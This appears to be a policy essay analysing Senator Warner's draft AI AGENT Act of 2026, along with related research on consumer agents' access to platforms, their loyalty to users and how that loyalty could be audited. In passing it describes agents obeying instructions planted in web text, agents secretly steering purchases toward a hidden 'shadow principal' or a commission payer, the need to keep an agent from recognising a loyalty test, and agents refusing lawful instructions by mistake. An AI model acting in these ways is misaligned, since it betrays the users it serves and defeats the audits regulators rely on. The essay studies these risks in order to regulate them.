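Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the official record, lists him as the only sponsor. The bill seems to have kept the draft's structure, since it has the same title and stated purpose, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT, 2026) describes the same main parts. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

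The June text, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026), calls the software a "custodial user agent", meaning an agent that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large platform for her in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A large platform is a consumer service, such as a shop or social network, that had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Amazon presumably qualifies, but a specialist toner store would not, so it could still turn Ana's agent away.

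Admission to a large platform would work roughly like this:

1. The provider registers with the FTC, which may let it vouch for its own compliance. The FTC or an independent certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.
2. The user authorizes the agent, in a form that the platform can verify.
3. The agent enters through an interface that the platform maintains. It can shop, post or change settings there, but it has no greater access than the user has.
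4. The user can withdraw her authorization, and the platform must promptly learn that she has done so.

The draft doesn't clearly require the evaluation to finish before an agent gets access to a platform, so the platform might have to admit an agent that nobody outside its provider had checked. A person who runs an agent only for herself also counts as a provider and would have to register.

DWT points out that the draft bill gives agents a separate "door" and does not address agents that control the user's own browser. Comet works that way, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling that the user is the one who enters would still matter. The bill also leaves federal privacy and security provisions unchanged, and a platform could argue that these include the hacking statute.

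Once inside, the agent would owe its user several duties. It must:

- protect her data and use it only for the service she delegated, never for advertising or profiling
- not benefit itself at her expense, cause her foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to her on request
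- not pass its authority to another company's AI without her specific permission

The W3C's duties are similar but not binding. Under the draft Act, the FTC could fine a provider or remove it from the register, and no provider could opt out of the duties through its terms of service.

### Who pays when a registered agent goes wrong

Suppose Ana's agent is registered and buys the $140 double pack on Amazon. It has plainly acted against her directions, and she can demand records that her provider might otherwise withhold. But the draft doesn't give her a refund or a right to sue. She can complain to the FTC, which can sometimes recover money for consumers from companies that break its rules but is unlikely to bring a case over one order.

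Her complaint might not even count against the provider. The draft requires providers to take "reasonable measures" to keep their agents compliant, but it attributes an agent's own violations to the provider only if they form "a pattern or practice".

DWT identifies the same gap more generally. The bill does not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent exceeds its authorization, or settle when an agent can bind its user. On a related question, the draft would have a working group of federal agencies propose ways to prevent harm from agents' actions that result from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". But the group's task covers only harm to businesses and the government, and does not mention consumers.

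This omission could leave Ana worse off. A verified authorization, like a card network's token, would be evidence that her agent had permission to buy. It would help her only if it also showed Amazon her limit. The draft would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to identify or develop standards for credentials that carry such limits. However, *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, notes that the draft does not require providers to adopt those standards in order to register (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026).

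### Why an agent might inherit its user's rights

If Ana may order toner through her Amazon account, she is still the only customer when she sends an agent to do it. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) compare the agent to someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't. Blocking that person blocks the patient's own authority. They also compare the agent to a browser, which a site shouldn't be able to choose for its visitors.

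They would therefore adopt a strong presumption against blocking authorized agents. Agents would have to identify themselves, and platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents. A platform could restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, using the least restrictive means that worked.

Platforms already forbid people to share their accounts with other people, and one could object that letting an AI agent use an account is no different. Pattison and colleagues answer that a human borrower gets something he might otherwise have paid for, while an AI agent was never going to be a customer. That is true of the software, but its provider may gain data or commissions from the visit. Pattison and colleagues accept that an agent collecting training data for its provider has gone beyond what the user delegated. Their case for access therefore depends on the agent being loyal to the user,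 as Warner's does.

The argument can also hurt users. If the agent is only Ana's means of using her own account, Amazon can say that whatever it orders is her order. She can't easily use the argument to get the agent onto the site and then reject the same argument when she disputes a purchase. A legislature could still treat the visit as hers and make the provider reimburse her when the agent departs from her instructions.

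Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, reach a similar position through economics. They model bargaining among a user, an agent provider and a platform, each of which must invest before knowing how the others will behave. If the platform can exclude agents at will, the provider faces what economists call hold-up. Suppose a provider could spend $6 million adapting its agent to one store and create $10 million of value. If the store can then demand half of that value by threatening to block the agent, the provider gets $5 million, which is $1 million less than it spent. Because the provider foresees this, it doesn't invest.

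Giving users full control removes that threat, but the provider then spends too little on safety, because some of the harm from a careless agent falls on the platform or on other people. Zhang and Xu propose certification, under which the platform must admit an agent that meets a standard and may exclude one that doesn't. In their simulations this wasted less value than either extreme, though they chose the parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from a real dispute. The result also assumes that certifiers can measure the risk reasonably well, and loyalty is much harder to measure than the number of requests an agent sends.

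### The platforms' objections

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. Warner's draft lets a platform set reasonable usage limits and charge agents that exceed them, if the fee is proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of serving them.

Security is a harder problem. DWT asks how many more ways to attack a platform compulsory access would create. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that automated visits can also make fraud harder to detect by weakening the signals that distinguish a customer from a thief. The draft lets a platform set necessary security standards and shut out an agent that fails them. The agent's provider then has 14 days to fix the problem and can appeal to the FTC. This seems sensible for known weaknesses, but a registered agent can still obey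 instructions planted in the text it reads. The draft's separate power to exclude agents for fraud applies only to those that facilitate it "repeatedly".

Platforms also stand to lose business, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest toner doesn't look at advertisements. Pattison and colleagues reply that people may lawfully use ad blockers, and that protecting advertising revenue may not be a legitimate reason to exclude agents. But a site may also refuse to serve a person until she turns off her ad blocker, so the legality of ad blockers doesn't establish that a site must admit agents.

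Finally, platforms say that they own their systems and have no general duty to help competitors. The Supreme Court largely supported that view in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Pattison and colleagues accept that existing competition law is unlikely to open platforms to agents, and they want legislators to change the law. They also argue that platforms present themselves as neutral forums, but this argument fits a social network or an open marketplace better than a shop selling its own stock.

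### How often websites refuse agents

Agents that identify themselves are already at a disadvantage. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compared what 10,000 of the most popular websites sent to an ordinary browser with what they sent to a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User, the name that OpenAI's software uses when it fetches pages for a user. The two visitors were otherwise identical. The researchers fetched each page several times as a browser to discount ordinary changes such as rotating headlines.

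The self-declared agent received the same page on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Sites refused it between 18% and 28% of the time, depending on which AI name the researchers used. They refused a visitor calling itself Firefox 0.5% of the time and an unknown bot 5.7%.

These figures overstate how often sites refuse genuine agents. The researchers' visitor claimed to be ChatGPT-User but came from an address that did not belong to OpenAI, so a site could reasonably have treated it as an impostor. Chen and colleagues also requested 326 pages with Anthropic's real fetching software, which comes from a published address. It received 77% of the pages that had been denied to their imitation. If that share held for all refusing sites, the refusal rate would fall from 21% to about 5%.

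The study also left out login and cart pages, so it measured reading but not shopping. Still, it helps explain why Perplexity preferred not to announce its Assistant. It also supports the part of Warner's bill that would let agents prove who they are, because many sites seem to object to a name they can't verify. Most of the refusals it measured did not appear in the sites' published rules for bots, so a user whose agent returned a poor answer would often not know why.

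### Whose interests the agent serves

An agent can prove who its user is and still favour what Lee calls a "shadow principal", a company that shapes the agent's choices without being seen. Suppose a developer has secretly instructed Ana's agent to prefer partner stores. Ana can see that the cartridge is within her budget, and the store can see her credentials, but neither can see the instruction.

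Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon, whose Buy for Me feature is now part of Alexa for Shopping. Amazon earns more if customers stay with its own products and advertisers, and it does not tell users how the agent weighs these interests. This is evidence that Amazon has a motive to steer users, but does not prove that it does. Goodman (2026) writes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the draft's duties would also cover platforms' own agents, such as Alexa.

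The Stanford brief would place a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting in fields such as finance and healthcare. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users in ways that materially harm them, and get consent before taking certain high-stakes actions or using a customer's data for anything beyond her instructions. Disclosure alone would not be enough, because a user rarely sees the options her agent rejected. According to the brief, Congress or a regulator must create the duty, since ordinary agency law requires more direct control than users have.

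Sen. Mark Warner's draft would not ban commissions outright. His office's summary, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, says providers might earn money from affiliate links, provided that the agent does not put its own interests above the consumer's. An investigator would therefore have to show that a commission changed the agent's choice, not just that one existed.

### What experiments on shopping agents have found

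Agents can choose badly even when nobody is paying them to. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store and sent agents running on different models to shop there. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels to measure the effect of each. All the models favoured products in the top row, though they preferred different columns. A "sponsored" label made them less likely to choose a product, while a platform endorsement made them more likely to. Small changes to a product's description, aimed at AI buyers, could substantially increase a seller's market share.

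In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers created a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, so responding quickly was 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality.

These biases are failures of care more than of loyalty, because the agents weren't serving anyone else. But a store can exploit them by choosing what goes in the top row, and a seller can exploit them by making its software reply first.

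In the test that Cheong and colleagues cite, the preference for sponsored products is closer to disloyalty. That preference doesn't necessarily conflict with the mock-store result. A "sponsored" label in a store means that the seller paid the store, so an agent's bias against the label doesn't show how the agent would treat a seller that paid the agent's own provider.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

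Complete loyalty would cause problems too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should make AI agents refuse orders to break important laws. A human subordinate might refuse to help with a crime out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent that only obeyed orders would carry it out. The paper suggests that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without making them persons with rights.

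This would make agents less like tools. A browser will submit a fraudulent order as well as an honest one, but a law-following agent would have to judge whether its user's request was lawful, which is closer to what we expect of an employee. This need not weaken the case for attributing to the user whatever the agent does carry out, since employers are held responsible for the actions of employees who are free to refuse crimes. But an agent could also refuse a lawful instruction by mistake, so its user would have less control over it than over a browser.

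Warner's draft has no express rule about illegal orders. An agent that refused one would probably not breach its duty to the user, because the draft forbids acting against her directions but not declining to act. If the agent obeyed such orders, the platform could eventually exclude it for repeatedly facilitating fraud.

### Whether anyone could check an agent's loyalty

Goodman doubts that current technology can reliably record why an agent did something. The draft requires records only of actions, so the records might show that Ana's agent chose a partner store without showing that the partnership was the reason. An agent must also infer what its user cares about, such as price, quality or speed. Goodman thinks it may be hard to tell an honest mistake about those preferences from favouritism.

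Private lawsuits would not help much. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a user typically can't see this kind of breach and loses little money from each one. They propose that companies report serious departures from users' instructions to the FTC, but a company is unlikely to report favouritism it designed.

A regulator could learn more from repeated tests like those in the mock store. Suppose it asks a travel agent program to book the same trip 1,000 times with no commission available, and the program picks a certain hotel 30% of the time. It then adds a commission from that hotel, changes nothing else, and runs another 1,000 bookings. The hotel's share rises to 45%. The standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the regulator can establish this without understanding the model's reasoning.

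To run this test, the regulator would need enough access to the provider's systems to switch the commission on and off, and it would have to keep the agent from recognizing the test. The FTC would also need to apply the results fairly. Goodman notes that the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss commissioners of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which makes it riskier to let the FTC decide which agents may enter the largest platforms.

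Such a test suits the draft's focus on a "pattern or practice", but it can't show why the agent made one particular booking. If the commission raised the hotel's share from 30% to 45%, about a third of the bookings there happened because of the commission, but nobody could tell which ones. A legislature could order the provider to refund a third of the extra cost to every customer who stayed there, though Warner's draft doesn't include this remedy.
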